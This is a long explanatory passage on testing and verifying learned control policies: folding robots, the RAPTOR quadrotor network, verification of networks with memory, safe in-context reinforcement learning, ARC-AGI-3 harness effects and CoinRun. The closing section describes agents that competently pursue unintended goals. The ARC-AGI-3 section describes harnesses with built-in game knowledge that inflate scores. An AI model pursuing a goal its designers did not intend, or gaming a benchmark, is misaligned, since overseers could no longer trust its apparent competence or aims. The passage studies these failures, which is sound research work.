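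A buyer of a box-folding robot needs the failure rate for folding boxes. Each version folded 50 boxes without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The best-tested combination, the faster policy on towel folding, succeeded 250 times in a row, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1.2%. Lei and colleagues did not test the faster policy on removing oranges from the juicer because its movements there raised safety concerns. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the faster policy's perfect record excludes the task on which they most expected trouble.

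Getting the bound below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a failure, or 34 hours at about 41 seconds per box, not counting resets. Data collection, including demonstrations, averaged about 12 hours per task across all eight tasks.

AutoSERL also succeeded in all 50 tests on each of its six tasks, but the same bound of 5.8% may be too optimistic. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues measured the shortest training time after which the policy succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of passing such a test. If researchers tested ten such policies, the chance that at least one would pass would be 55%. The 3/n rule is valid only if they choose the policy first and then test it on new attempts.

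### What practice does to predictability

Practice can make a robot better at a task but its next attempt harder to predict. On the screw task, practice raised the RL Token robot's success rate from 20% to 65%. An observer who always predicted failure before practice would have been right 80% of the time, while one who always predicted success afterwards would have been right only 65% of the time. The success rate would have to exceed 80% for the outcome to be easier to predict than before practice. The policies in RL-100 exceeded that rate, so an observer could confidently predict their test results.

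Practice can also change how a robot succeeds. It removed much of the VLA's hesitation at the Ethernet socket but introduced the wiggling, which an inspector could not have foreseen from the demonstrations. After practice, AutoSERL's robot inserted a plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in its only demonstration. Shorter paths usually save time, but a demonstrated path may be long because the person was avoiding an obstacle. If the obstacle is absent during practice, the reward does not discourage a shortcut through the space it occupied.

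Good results may also fail to carry over to changed conditions. RL-100 coped well with some changes without further training:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| Different surface for pushing or bowling | 100% |
| Water instead of nuts for pouring | 90% |
| New box shape and orientation | 90% |
| Other objects in the way while pushing | 80% |
| New towel shape | 80% |

These are strong results for a robot that had never encountered the changes, but a policy that never failed in its ordinary tests now failed up to one time in five. Pouring into a new container succeeded only 60% of the time, even after 1 to 3 hours of extra training. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each was based on few trials.

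Changes in appearance have received less attention. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that earlier work on practice with human corrections does not explicitly consider visual robustness. A pretrained VLA may help because its training covered many scenes, but Xu and colleagues mainly varied the starting positions rather than the scene's appearance. A success rate measured under one laboratory's lighting is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would work in a factory where daylight changes the lighting.

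### More demonstrations instead of practice

Engineers can also try to make a robot reliable by collecting more demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four policies that learned only by imitation. A low-cost arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The two most successful policies were ACT, which learned the task from scratch, and π0.5, a pretrained VLA:

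| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | – | 28 of 40 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | about 70% |

Pretraining helped π0.5 a lot when data were scarce, but ACT did better from 100 demonstrations on, although Cowling says the study does not fully settle by how much. Most of π0.5's remaining failures came when it tried to grasp the ball, the kind of contact that robots practise with RL Token. More demonstrations did not remove these failures, but Cowling used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so π0.5 may have needed longer training.

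More data did not always produce the intended behavior. A policy called Diffusion Policy rarely started moving because it had learned to wait from demonstrations that began with a pause of about 3 seconds while the operator got ready. Removing the pauses solved the problem. How engineers adjusted π0.5 also mattered more than the amount of data. It succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts when they trained less than 0.1% of its weights, and in 130 of 200 when they trained the whole part that produces movements.

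In *FOMI* (2026), π0.5 improved more steadily. Its success rate rose from 42% with 25 demonstrations per task to 59% with 50 and 78% with 100, using demonstrations that people recorded without a robot. With 25 demonstrations recorded on the robot itself, the success rate was 71%, so the number of demonstrations is a poor guide to reliability unless one also knows how people collected them.

Cowling also found that when the same policy repeated a block of ten attempts, the number of successes differed by two on average. SLAC's results on its four tasks, 9, 8, 9 and 7 successes out of 10, differ by no more than two, so they do not show which task the robot had learned best.

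## One fixed network that adapts to many different quadrotors

A robot arm that practises changes its network's weights, but an agent can also adapt in context, with frozen weights, if its network keeps a running record of recent events. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained such a network to fly quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. It has only 2,084 parameters, and it flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. The network adapts to each new quadrotor, but its task of flying to a position or along a path stays the same.

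### Why a policy without memory has to be cautious

Engineers often train quadrotor policies in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. No simulator matches the real aircraft exactly, so a policy that works in simulation may fail in the air, a problem known as the *simulation-to-reality gap*. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training the policy on many simulated aircraft that differ in mass, motors and other properties, in the hope that the real one falls within their range.

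*GzDRL* (2026) measured the effect on a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum. A policy trained on aircraft that varied by up to 10% earned 7% less reward during training than one trained on a single aircraft, but 46% more in 1,000 test episodes with varied aircraft. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), quadrotors had to fly through moving gaps. When the gap moved at 3 m/s or more, the policy trained with randomisation kept it in view, while the policy trained without randomisation soon lost sight of it.

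Wide ranges have a cost, though. Let R be an aircraft's maximum thrust divided by its weight, and let u be the fraction of maximum thrust that the policy commands. An upright quadrotor then accelerates upwards at

a = g(Ru − 1)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose it is descending at 4 m/s and must stop at a certain height. With R = 5, full thrust stops it within 0.2 m, but with R = 1.5 it needs 1.6 m. A policy that sees only the current height and speed can't tell which aircraft it is flying, so it must start braking 1.6 m early with both. Eschmann and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of domain randomisation without memory. The policy has to choose the action that saves the least capable aircraft, even if the one it is flying could do better.

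A policy with memory can compare its commands with their results. Rearranging the formula gives

R = (1 + a/g)/u

At half thrust, an aircraft with R = 2 hovers, while one with R = 4 gains almost 1 m/s in a tenth of a second. After a few such observations, the policy can brake earlier if the aircraft is weaker.

Memory therefore makes much wider ranges practical. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied a racing drone's mass by 5% and its thrust by 10%. In RAPTOR's training, the heaviest aircraft could weigh 250 times as much as the lightest.

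### From a robot hand to a flying robot

The idea is older than RAPTOR. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained policies entirely in simulation and then used them on a real five-fingered hand. Their program kept making the simulated variants harder and more diverse. Policies with memory showed clear signs of having learned to adapt during use, although nobody had programmed a method for this.

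*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to a four-legged robot. The method combines a basic walking policy with an adaptation module, a second network that adjusts the walking to the conditions. The robot learned in simulation and then walked over sand, rocks, stairs and slippery ground without further training.

Later work brought this approach to quadrotors. Eschmann and colleagues compare RAPTOR with *A Learning-Based Quadcopter Controller With Extreme Adaptation* (2025), whose network has 114,872 parameters. That controller flew two fairly similar quadrotors, with R = 3.23 and R = 3.62, and needed another controller to supply its target thrust and turn rates. RAPTOR's network is 55 times smaller and sets the speed of each motor directly.

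### A thousand teachers and one student

Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single policy with memory by reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would succeed. They then divided the problem into steps:

1. A program invents 1,000 quadrotors, with masses from 20 g to 5 kg and R from 1.5 to 5. It links related properties, so heavier aircraft generally have longer arms.
2. A separate policy, the *teacher*, learns to fly each quadrotor by reinforcement learning. It has no memory but receives information that most real quadrotors cannot measure, such as the speed of each motor.
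3. A single network with memory, the *student*, flies all the simulated quadrotors. At each moment, the program calculates the commands that the aircraft's own teacher would have given.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of commands.

The student receives 22 numbers, which give the aircraft's position, orientation, speed, rate of rotation and previous commands. They don't include the aircraft's mass or strength, or indicate which teacher to imitate. To imitate the right teacher for each aircraft, the student has to infer the relevant properties from how the aircraft responds. It stores the result in 16 numbers, called the *hidden state*, which it updates at every step.

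After the first 10 of 1,000 rounds, the student's own commands control all the practice flights. The student therefore gets into the situations its errors cause, and the teachers' commands show it how to recover.

The fast adaptation depends on a lot of earlier experience. The thousand teachers each practised for a million steps, which at 100 steps per second comes to about 116 days of simulated flight in total. A laptop was still enough to train all the teachers in about 34 hours and the student in 1.9 hours.

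Eschmann and colleagues also checked whether the hidden state contains information about the aircraft. They fitted a linear formula that estimates R from the hidden state's 16 numbers. On new simulated flights, it explained 95% of the variation in R, with a typical error of about 0.22. An inspector could use such a formula to see when the network's estimate of an aircraft's strength is wrong. But the formula covers only one property, and a good fit doesn't show exactly how the network uses the information.

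### Flight tests

Eschmann and colleagues tested the network under a wide range of conditions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Figure-eight path in 5.5 seconds, real quadrotors | Typical position error of 0.17–0.29 m |
| Activation in mid-air at 4.5 m/s | Stable hover |
| Wind of 7 m/s, with gusts up to 10 m/s | No sign of instability at up to 10 m/s over the ground |
| Payload of 1.2 kg | Stable hover; it could also follow paths with 0.6 kg |
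| Hard blow from below | Tilt of more than 90° and some loss of height, then recovery |
| Tool resting on top during flight | No lasting loss of height |
| One, two or three propellers replaced with a different type | Stable flight along a path |
| Flexible frame | Stable flight, although all training aircraft were rigid |
| Simulated aircraft with R of about 12 | Stable flight along fast paths, with a large height error |

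The network lost little accuracy by being able to fly many aircraft. On a 35 g Crazyflie, its typical error on the 5.5-second figure-eight was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for the researchers' earlier policy, trained for that aircraft alone. Two other learned policies for the Crazyflie had errors of 0.23 m and 0.25 m.

The mid-air test is the hardest test of how quickly the network adapts, because its memory is blank at activation and the aircraft is already moving fast. Eschmann and colleagues write that the network adapts within milliseconds, but they don't report how long the aircraft takes to reach stable flight in this test. It would take longer than milliseconds even if the network adapted instantly. A quadrotor with R = 2 can brake horizontally at no more than about 1.7 g without losing height, so it needs at least a quarter of a second to stop from 4.5 m/s.

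Across the real quadrotors, the error on the 5.5-second path averaged 0.20 m, with a standard deviation of 0.04 m. Adaptation therefore makes the path easier to predict. An observer who knew the intended path could predict an unfamiliar quadrotor's position to within a few tens of centimetres without knowing its weight or motor strength, but its motor commands would be much harder to predict.

The tests are better evidence that the network can fly a wide range of quadrotors than that it does so reliably. If the ten real quadrotors were a random sample of all designs, ten successes would be consistent with failure on up to 26% of designs. The researchers also avoided pushing the larger quadrotors to their limits, because a crash would have been costly. They pushed several small ones further, and some stayed stable but flew so inaccurately that the figure-eight was barely recognisable.

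### When the network misreads the aircraft

Some quadrotors slowly bobbed up and down. Their speed readings came from cameras in the room and probably arrived late. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. A delay can matter because, under the formula for R, the aircraft seems weaker than it is when the policy has increased the thrust but the speed reading hasn't changed yet. The MH-96 on the X-15 had a similar weakness, since electrical noise could make its gain seem too high.

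Blending in data from the quadrotor's accelerometer greatly reduced the bobbing. The researchers acknowledge that the network relies too heavily on speed readings and suggest adding noise and delays to its training. The racing drone's training already included random delays of up to 40 milliseconds in carrying out commands.

They also found that small errors in the simulated mass or thrust mattered less than delays and other quirks of the flight software. Domain randomisation prepares a policy only for the differences that its designers thought to include. RAPTOR's designers varied the aircraft's physical properties very widely but assumed its sensors were prompt and accurate.

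Changes in the target can also mislead a policy with memory. The network receives the aircraft's position and speed relative to the target, so when the target suddenly speeds up, the aircraft's own speed appears to jump. This apparent jump can resemble the effect of an impossibly powerful aircraft or stronger gravity. A policy without memory doesn't have this problem, because it responds to each error separately. Half of the simulated training flights used randomly moving targets to reduce the problem, but these targets moved smoothly, so the network had little or no training on sudden jumps.

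The large height error at R = 12 shows another limit, which is that adaptation worked much less accurately beyond the training range than inside it. Such an aircraft needs only 8% of its maximum thrust to hover, whereas those in training needed between 20% and 67%. When the researchers limited its thrust to five times its weight, it followed the path very accurately.

### What fixed weights do for verification

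Because the weights are fixed, the network that flies the quadrotor is the same one that was tested, and anyone can confirm this by comparing the two files. The network also starts with the same blank memory each time, so a given sequence of observations always produces the same commands. Neither is true of a robot that updates its weights during use.

But the same observation can call for different commands after different histories. When a quadrotor hovers at its target, the right command is 20% of maximum thrust if R = 5 and 67% if R = 1.5. A test must therefore cover sequences of states as well as individual states. Twelve numbers describe a quadrotor's position, orientation, speed and rotation. Trying only two values of each gives 4,096 states, but more than a billion billion sequences of five states. Most of these sequences are physically impossible, so the difficulty is finding the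 ones that can occur.

A proof can cover many sequences at once. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) worked out the limits of such proofs for a broad class of networks in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. A program can in principle always decide whether an agent meets a requirement that covers a fixed number of steps. No program can decide every case when the requirement must hold forever, but a program can decide some of them, for example by finding a set of safe states that the agent can never leave.

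Even a fixed number of steps can be difficult to verify. A fast method calculates upper and lower limits for each quantity and passes them to the next step, but the limits can become much too wide. In a small example from Hosseini and colleagues, the upper limit on a network's output rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps, although the true output is always 0. An exact method avoids this, but it adds variables at every step, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between computation and accuracy for controllers without memory.

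In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) calculated exactly which states a simulated pair of carts could reach. The controller had 8 memory units, and a second network with 4 units modeled the carts. The calculation went as far as step 5, with steps 0.1 seconds apart. At step 5, nine units in the networks could each be on or off, giving up to 512 combinations. The result is exact for the two networks, but real carts could behave differently from the model.

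Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced an exact calculation with sampling. Their method, RNN-ProVe, checks an agent's next action in a given situation after many possible histories. It first trains a classifier on memory contents recorded during the agent's training. The classifier then rejects random memory contents that no real history is likely to produce. In their navigation tests, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The table gives the share of histories that led the agent to choose a bad action:

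| Grid | Memory units | Slower, exact method | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.4%, after 3.7 minutes | 1.4% ± 1.0 | 24% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.0%, after 17.5 minutes | 13.4% ± 1.1 | 21% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result after 45 minutes | 0.8% ± 2.6 | 5% |

Each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.03 seconds once the classifier was ready. The margins hold with 99% confidence. In another task, the method handled networks with up to 32 memory units. As the last column shows, counting impossible histories on the smallest grid made the agent look about 17 times worse than it was.

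The 13% on the middle grid should concern testers, because those agents had performed well in training. It isn't their crash rate in use, since some histories may be much rarer than others. The classifier also depends on the histories it was trained on and could reject an unusual history that later occurs.

Rare failures are even harder to measure because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. In an example from Marzari and Marchesini, about 10,000 samples keep the sampling error within 2%. Keeping it within 0.02% would take about 100 million.

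RAPTOR's memory, a hidden state of 16 units, is no larger than those RNN-ProVe has handled. The greater obstacle is that RNN-ProVe works with a limited number of separate positions and actions, while a quadrotor's position and motor speeds vary continuously. Zhang and Xu's exact method handles continuous movement but stopped at step 5, and a five-minute flight at RAPTOR's training rate has 30,000 steps. A proof for RAPTOR would also need to cover every aircraft the network might fly, because a proof for only one would lose much of the benefit of a single network.

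## Agents that learn an unfamiliar task without changing their weights

RAPTOR's network adjusts to an unknown quadrotor, but its task never changes, whereas other agents with fixed weights have to find out what their task is. For example, an agent might start in a dark room, a grid in which it perceives only its own position, and earn a reward when it reaches a hidden goal. In its first attempt, or *episode*, it can only search. If its network receives a record of its earlier actions and rewards, the agent can go straight to the goal in the next episode. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*.

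### Training a network to imitate learning

One way to produce such an agent is *algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns one task from scratch, such as a dark room with the goal in a particular corner.
2. Engineers record the whole process, including the clumsy first episodes.
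3. They repeat this for many tasks.
4. A network learns to predict each recorded action from the current state s and the history H, which contains everything earlier in that recording. Its loss is −log π(a | s, H), where π is the probability it gave to the recorded action a. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and one of 0.9 gives 0.11.
5. Engineers freeze the weights and put the network in a new room with an empty history. It now carries out the actions it predicts, and the results fill the history.

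In the recordings, later actions are generally better than earlier ones, so a network that has learned to continue them tends to act better as its own history grows. RAPTOR's student, by contrast, copied teachers that had already finished learning. Moeini and colleagues also tried a less demanding version of distillation, which used the actions of one skilled policy, with random errors added, instead of recordings of learning. It failed when the goal and obstacles were in unfamiliar places, which suggests that the network needs examples of learning as well as skill.

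Imitating a learner also means imitating its mistakes. For a version of the method meant to be safe, Moeini and colleagues recorded some programs from their harmful early exploration through to almost harmless behaviour, so the examples the network learned to copy included the harmful exploration.

The main alternative, *reinforcement pretraining*, trains the network to maximize its total reward over a series of episodes in the same task. A detour that reveals the goal in the first episode increases the reward in later ones, so the network can develop its own way of exploring. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) was an early large-scale example.

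### Games without instructions

Large language models can also improve when their input includes earlier attempts and rewards. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that measures how quickly an AI system learns something unfamiliar. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and reserved for official tests, and 55 are for a private competition.

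The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games that each show a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and offer a few keys, a click on a cell, or both. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. They checked that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps could not complete any level after the first.

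The score measures sample efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. If people need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a actions, the system scores (h/a)², up to 1. A system that takes 40 actions where people take 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions does not affect the score.

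The foundation says people can solve all the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, whereas OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Descriptions of the baseline also differ. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median of the players who completed the level. If the median player needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, that change alone multiplies an inefficient system's score by 2.25.

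The best launch score that The Decoder reported in March was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Some of this rise may come from Opus 5 knowing the type of game better. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When a Witness game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. As with other fast learners, a good result on one set of tasks may depend on a prior that suits those tasks.

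### The same weights with a different memory

Astra's 62.7% comes from the Standard *harness*, the software that passes each frame to the model and the model's action back to the game. On another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize tested both at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
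| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in how much of its past the model receives. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, a step called *compaction*.

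OpenAI had found in July that such settings can greatly affect the score. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is about 42 frames of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

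Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% therefore mixes two different tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, made this comparison.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts settings that are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. Such a harness can make a system look far more adaptable than it is. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

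The same Astra model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, so nobody can predict from its weights alone how well it will adapt. An inspector also needs to know what the surrounding software stores, shortens and deletes, and a change to that software is a reason to test again.

The better memory is also harder to inspect. On the Standard harness, testers can read Astra's notes, which use a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans, but even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

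With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observes that once leading models work out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. An average like 62.7% may therefore combine games played well with games barely understood, which would make it a poor predictor of the score on any single game.

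ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, because its score counts harmless and disastrous actions equally. Its designers argue that taking fewer actions means less exposure to hazards. But some games have an undo key, and ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

### A budget for harm in every episode

Moeini and colleagues treat each new task as a constrained Markov decision process. As with SOOPER and SBSRL, the limit on expected cost applies to every episode, including those where the agent is still exploring. Let Gₖ be the total reward, or *return*, of episode k, Cₖ its total cost and δ the budget for each episode.

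Their method, SCARED, uses reinforcement pretraining. At every step, the network receives the history, now including costs, and the budget that remains for the episode. Training maximises

E[Σ Gₖ] − λ Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − δ)

where λ is the price of exceeding the budget by one unit. Suppose the budget is 5, λ is 0.5, and three episodes have expected costs of 9, 4 and 2. Only the first exceeds the budget, by 4, so the penalty is 2. Without the "max", the two cheaper episodes would earn credits of 1 and 3, and the penalty for the dangerous first episode would disappear. After each round, λ changes in proportion to the largest excess, so it rises as long as any episode is over budget.

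This is an *exact penalty*, because a finite λ can be large enough that the agent never gains by exceeding the budget. If each extra unit of cost can bring at most 0.3 units of reward, exceeding the budget may increase reward minus penalty when λ is 0.2, but never when it is 0.4. A squared penalty, like the one that keeps RL Token's actor near the VLA's proposal, would be too weak near the limit. With λ = 0.4, it would subtract only 0.004 for an excess of 0.1 that could add 0.03 in reward.

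### Obstacles in unfamiliar places

The simplest test is a dark room of 9 × 9 cells with hidden obstacles (25, for example). Each step onto an obstacle gives a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Two other tasks use simulated robots called Point and Car, which also can't sense the goal or obstacles from a distance.

In all three tasks, training and testing used different layouts. The agent starts in the middle. During training, the chance of an obstacle or goal at distance d from the middle was proportional to e^(−αd), so most were nearby. In the tests, it was proportional to e^(αd), so most were near the edges. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions shrinks to zero as α grows, but they used α = 0.5, for which the formula gives an overlap of about half for the position of a single obstacle. Training therefore included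 a few obstacles near the edges.

The other two tasks are easier to generalise to. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant, a four-legged one, must move at target speeds that did not occur in training but lie within the training range.

On all five tasks, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the history grew. Safe algorithm distillation did fairly well in the dark room, but for the Ant its cost rose while its return fell. Two methods that updated their weights during the tests but didn't use the history across episodes also failed to become reliably safer. On these tasks, using the history was more useful than changing the weights.

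The agent also acted more boldly and earned higher returns when given a larger budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. An operator can therefore adjust the agent by changing the budget instead of retraining it, provided someone knows what budget is acceptable.

### Checking each action against what remains

SCARED learns to respect the budget during training, but nothing checks its actions afterwards. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check. The agent's weights still don't change in use. At each step, the shield works as follows:

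1. The SCARED policy proposes actions. In the dark room, the shield considers every possible action, and for robots with continuous movements it considers eight samples.
2. Four critics, which are networks trained to predict future cost, each estimate how much the episode will still cost after that action. The shield uses the highest estimate.
3. It subtracts this estimate from the remaining budget. The result is the action's *margin*.
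4. If the margin is negative, the shield makes the action less likely. In the basic formula, an action predicted to exceed the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 2 keeps 14%.

The critics receive a compressed summary of the state and history, so their estimates can change as the agent discovers where the obstacles are.

Kwon and colleagues compared SCARED with and without the shield on 100 test tasks for each kind:

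| Task | Average return, without → with | Average cost, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 → 324 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 → 154 | 1.84 → 0.35 |
| Point, from episode 3 | – | 4.00 → 2.99 |
| Car, from episode 2 | – | 2.95 → 2.37 |

The shield clearly helped in the dark room and for the Ant. HalfCheetah became safer but lost 39% of its return, perhaps because the network's predictions of the next state were least accurate there. Point and Car earned higher returns early on. Largely the same researchers developed both of the methods compared, so a test by another group would be valuable.

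### What the proofs cover

Moeini and colleagues prove that if SCARED's training rule reaches a point where neither the policy nor λ changes any more, the policy keeps its expected cost within the budget in every episode and earns as much reward as any policy that does so. They don't prove that training will reach such a point. The rule also assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for the current λ, which training a neural network can't ensure. Training can measure costs only on the tasks it samples, so the evidence that the agent will stay within budget when the obstacles are somewhere else comes from the tests, not the theorem.

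Kwon and colleagues' main theorem covers a single step and guarantees that the best margin available at the next step is at least the chosen action's margin, minus the critics' error and an allowance for errors in predicting the next state. If these errors add up to 0.1, a margin of 2 can fall only to 1.9. Over an episode of 75 steps, the same errors could add up to 7.5. The bound for a whole episode must also include the risk from every action with a higher predicted cost than the safest available action.

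The errors were not always small. In a related check on test data, the critics' estimates were high enough on about 90% of steps for three tasks, but on only 72% in the dark room and 71% for HalfCheetah. The shield also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the predicted cost. With 10 units left, it starts discouraging actions only when their predicted cost exceeds 12.5 or 15. The theorem covers the margin without this multiplier.

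The shield also allows actions with a negative margin. The agent took such actions in 1.6% of decisions in the dark room and 26% in HalfCheetah. A stricter version that rejected them whenever it could was not consistently safer, since it relies on the same critics. Kwon and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for the agent's behaviour as a whole.

### The first episodes

An agent that can't see obstacles has to hit some of them to learn where they are. If 25 obstacles lie at random among the 80 cells around the starting point, an agent that crosses four new cells has only a 22% chance of missing them all. No training method can eliminate the risk of entering a cell for the first time unless the layout follows a pattern the agent already knows. The budget is partly an allowance for this exploration, which is acceptable when a collision loses one point but not when it destroys the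 robot.

The results agree with this. SCARED's costs fall from episode to episode, so the early episodes are the most dangerous. Adding the shield made cost higher than with SCARED alone until the third episode for Point and the second for Car. When Kwon and colleagues averaged over all episodes and a range of budgets, the shield reduced cost by only 2.1% for Point and 1.0% for Car, so the extra cost at the start probably cancelled most of the later reduction.

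Moeini and colleagues limit the expected cost of each episode, whereas Kwon and colleagues limit the average over all episodes, which allows high costs in early ones. With a budget of 10, an agent could incur a cost of 80 in its first episode and 5 in each of the next fourteen and still meet the average limit exactly. The budgets for Point and Car were also generous, at 10 to 50, when typical costs after the first episodes were between 2 and 4, so staying within them on average is weak evidence of caution. The shield exceeded the average limit when the budget was close to zero, which is the case that matters most if even one collision is unacceptable.

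### When the history grows too long

More experience can also make these agents worse. Kwon and colleagues trained the policies for Point and Car on histories of about 20 episodes, then ran them for longer with the same weights. The network still received only the latest 1,500 steps, the same amount as in training.

| | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point, episode 20 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Point, episode 100 | 0.34 | 11.5 |
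| Car, episode 20 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Car, episode 50 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Car, episode 100 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

By episode 50, Car almost never reached its goal, though it caused little damage. Point became less successful and much more dangerous. Someone who had tested Point for 20 episodes would have seen a competent agent and no sign of what followed. Early trials therefore can't reliably bound an agent's later failure rate, even if its weights stay fixed.

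Training on longer histories helped in the dark room. Engineers could also clear the history before it grows beyond the length covered in training. But after each restart the agent would have to find the obstacles again, repeating the episodes in which it does the most damage.

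## CoinRun and the agent that stays skilled but pursues the wrong goal

The Car agent stopped reaching its goal once its history grew longer than in training. An agent can also keep all its skill in an unfamiliar situation but fail because it has learned a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin.

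### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The layouts varied, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting it. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

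In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But a program that only moved right and jumped, without any input from the screen, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and their agent earned almost the same reward as before, which means it collected most of its coins by accident.

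Langosco and colleagues also let the agent run through the wall at the end. It kept going right in all 114 cases, so its goal seems to have been to move right rather than to reach the wall. Yet its critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, so an inspector who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

The agent pursued the coin far more often when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins, and more often still when that share was larger. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

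### Lost skill, a wrong goal or a wrong reward

Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues a different goal. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal there, meaning that it could learn to do so with a little extra training. In both definitions, a goal is a description of behaviour, and the agent need not represent it internally.

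Two other failures, loss of skill and a wrongly specified reward, can look similar. Shah and colleagues illustrate the first with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, partly by following an expert partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the second with language models that learned from people's feedback on their answers.

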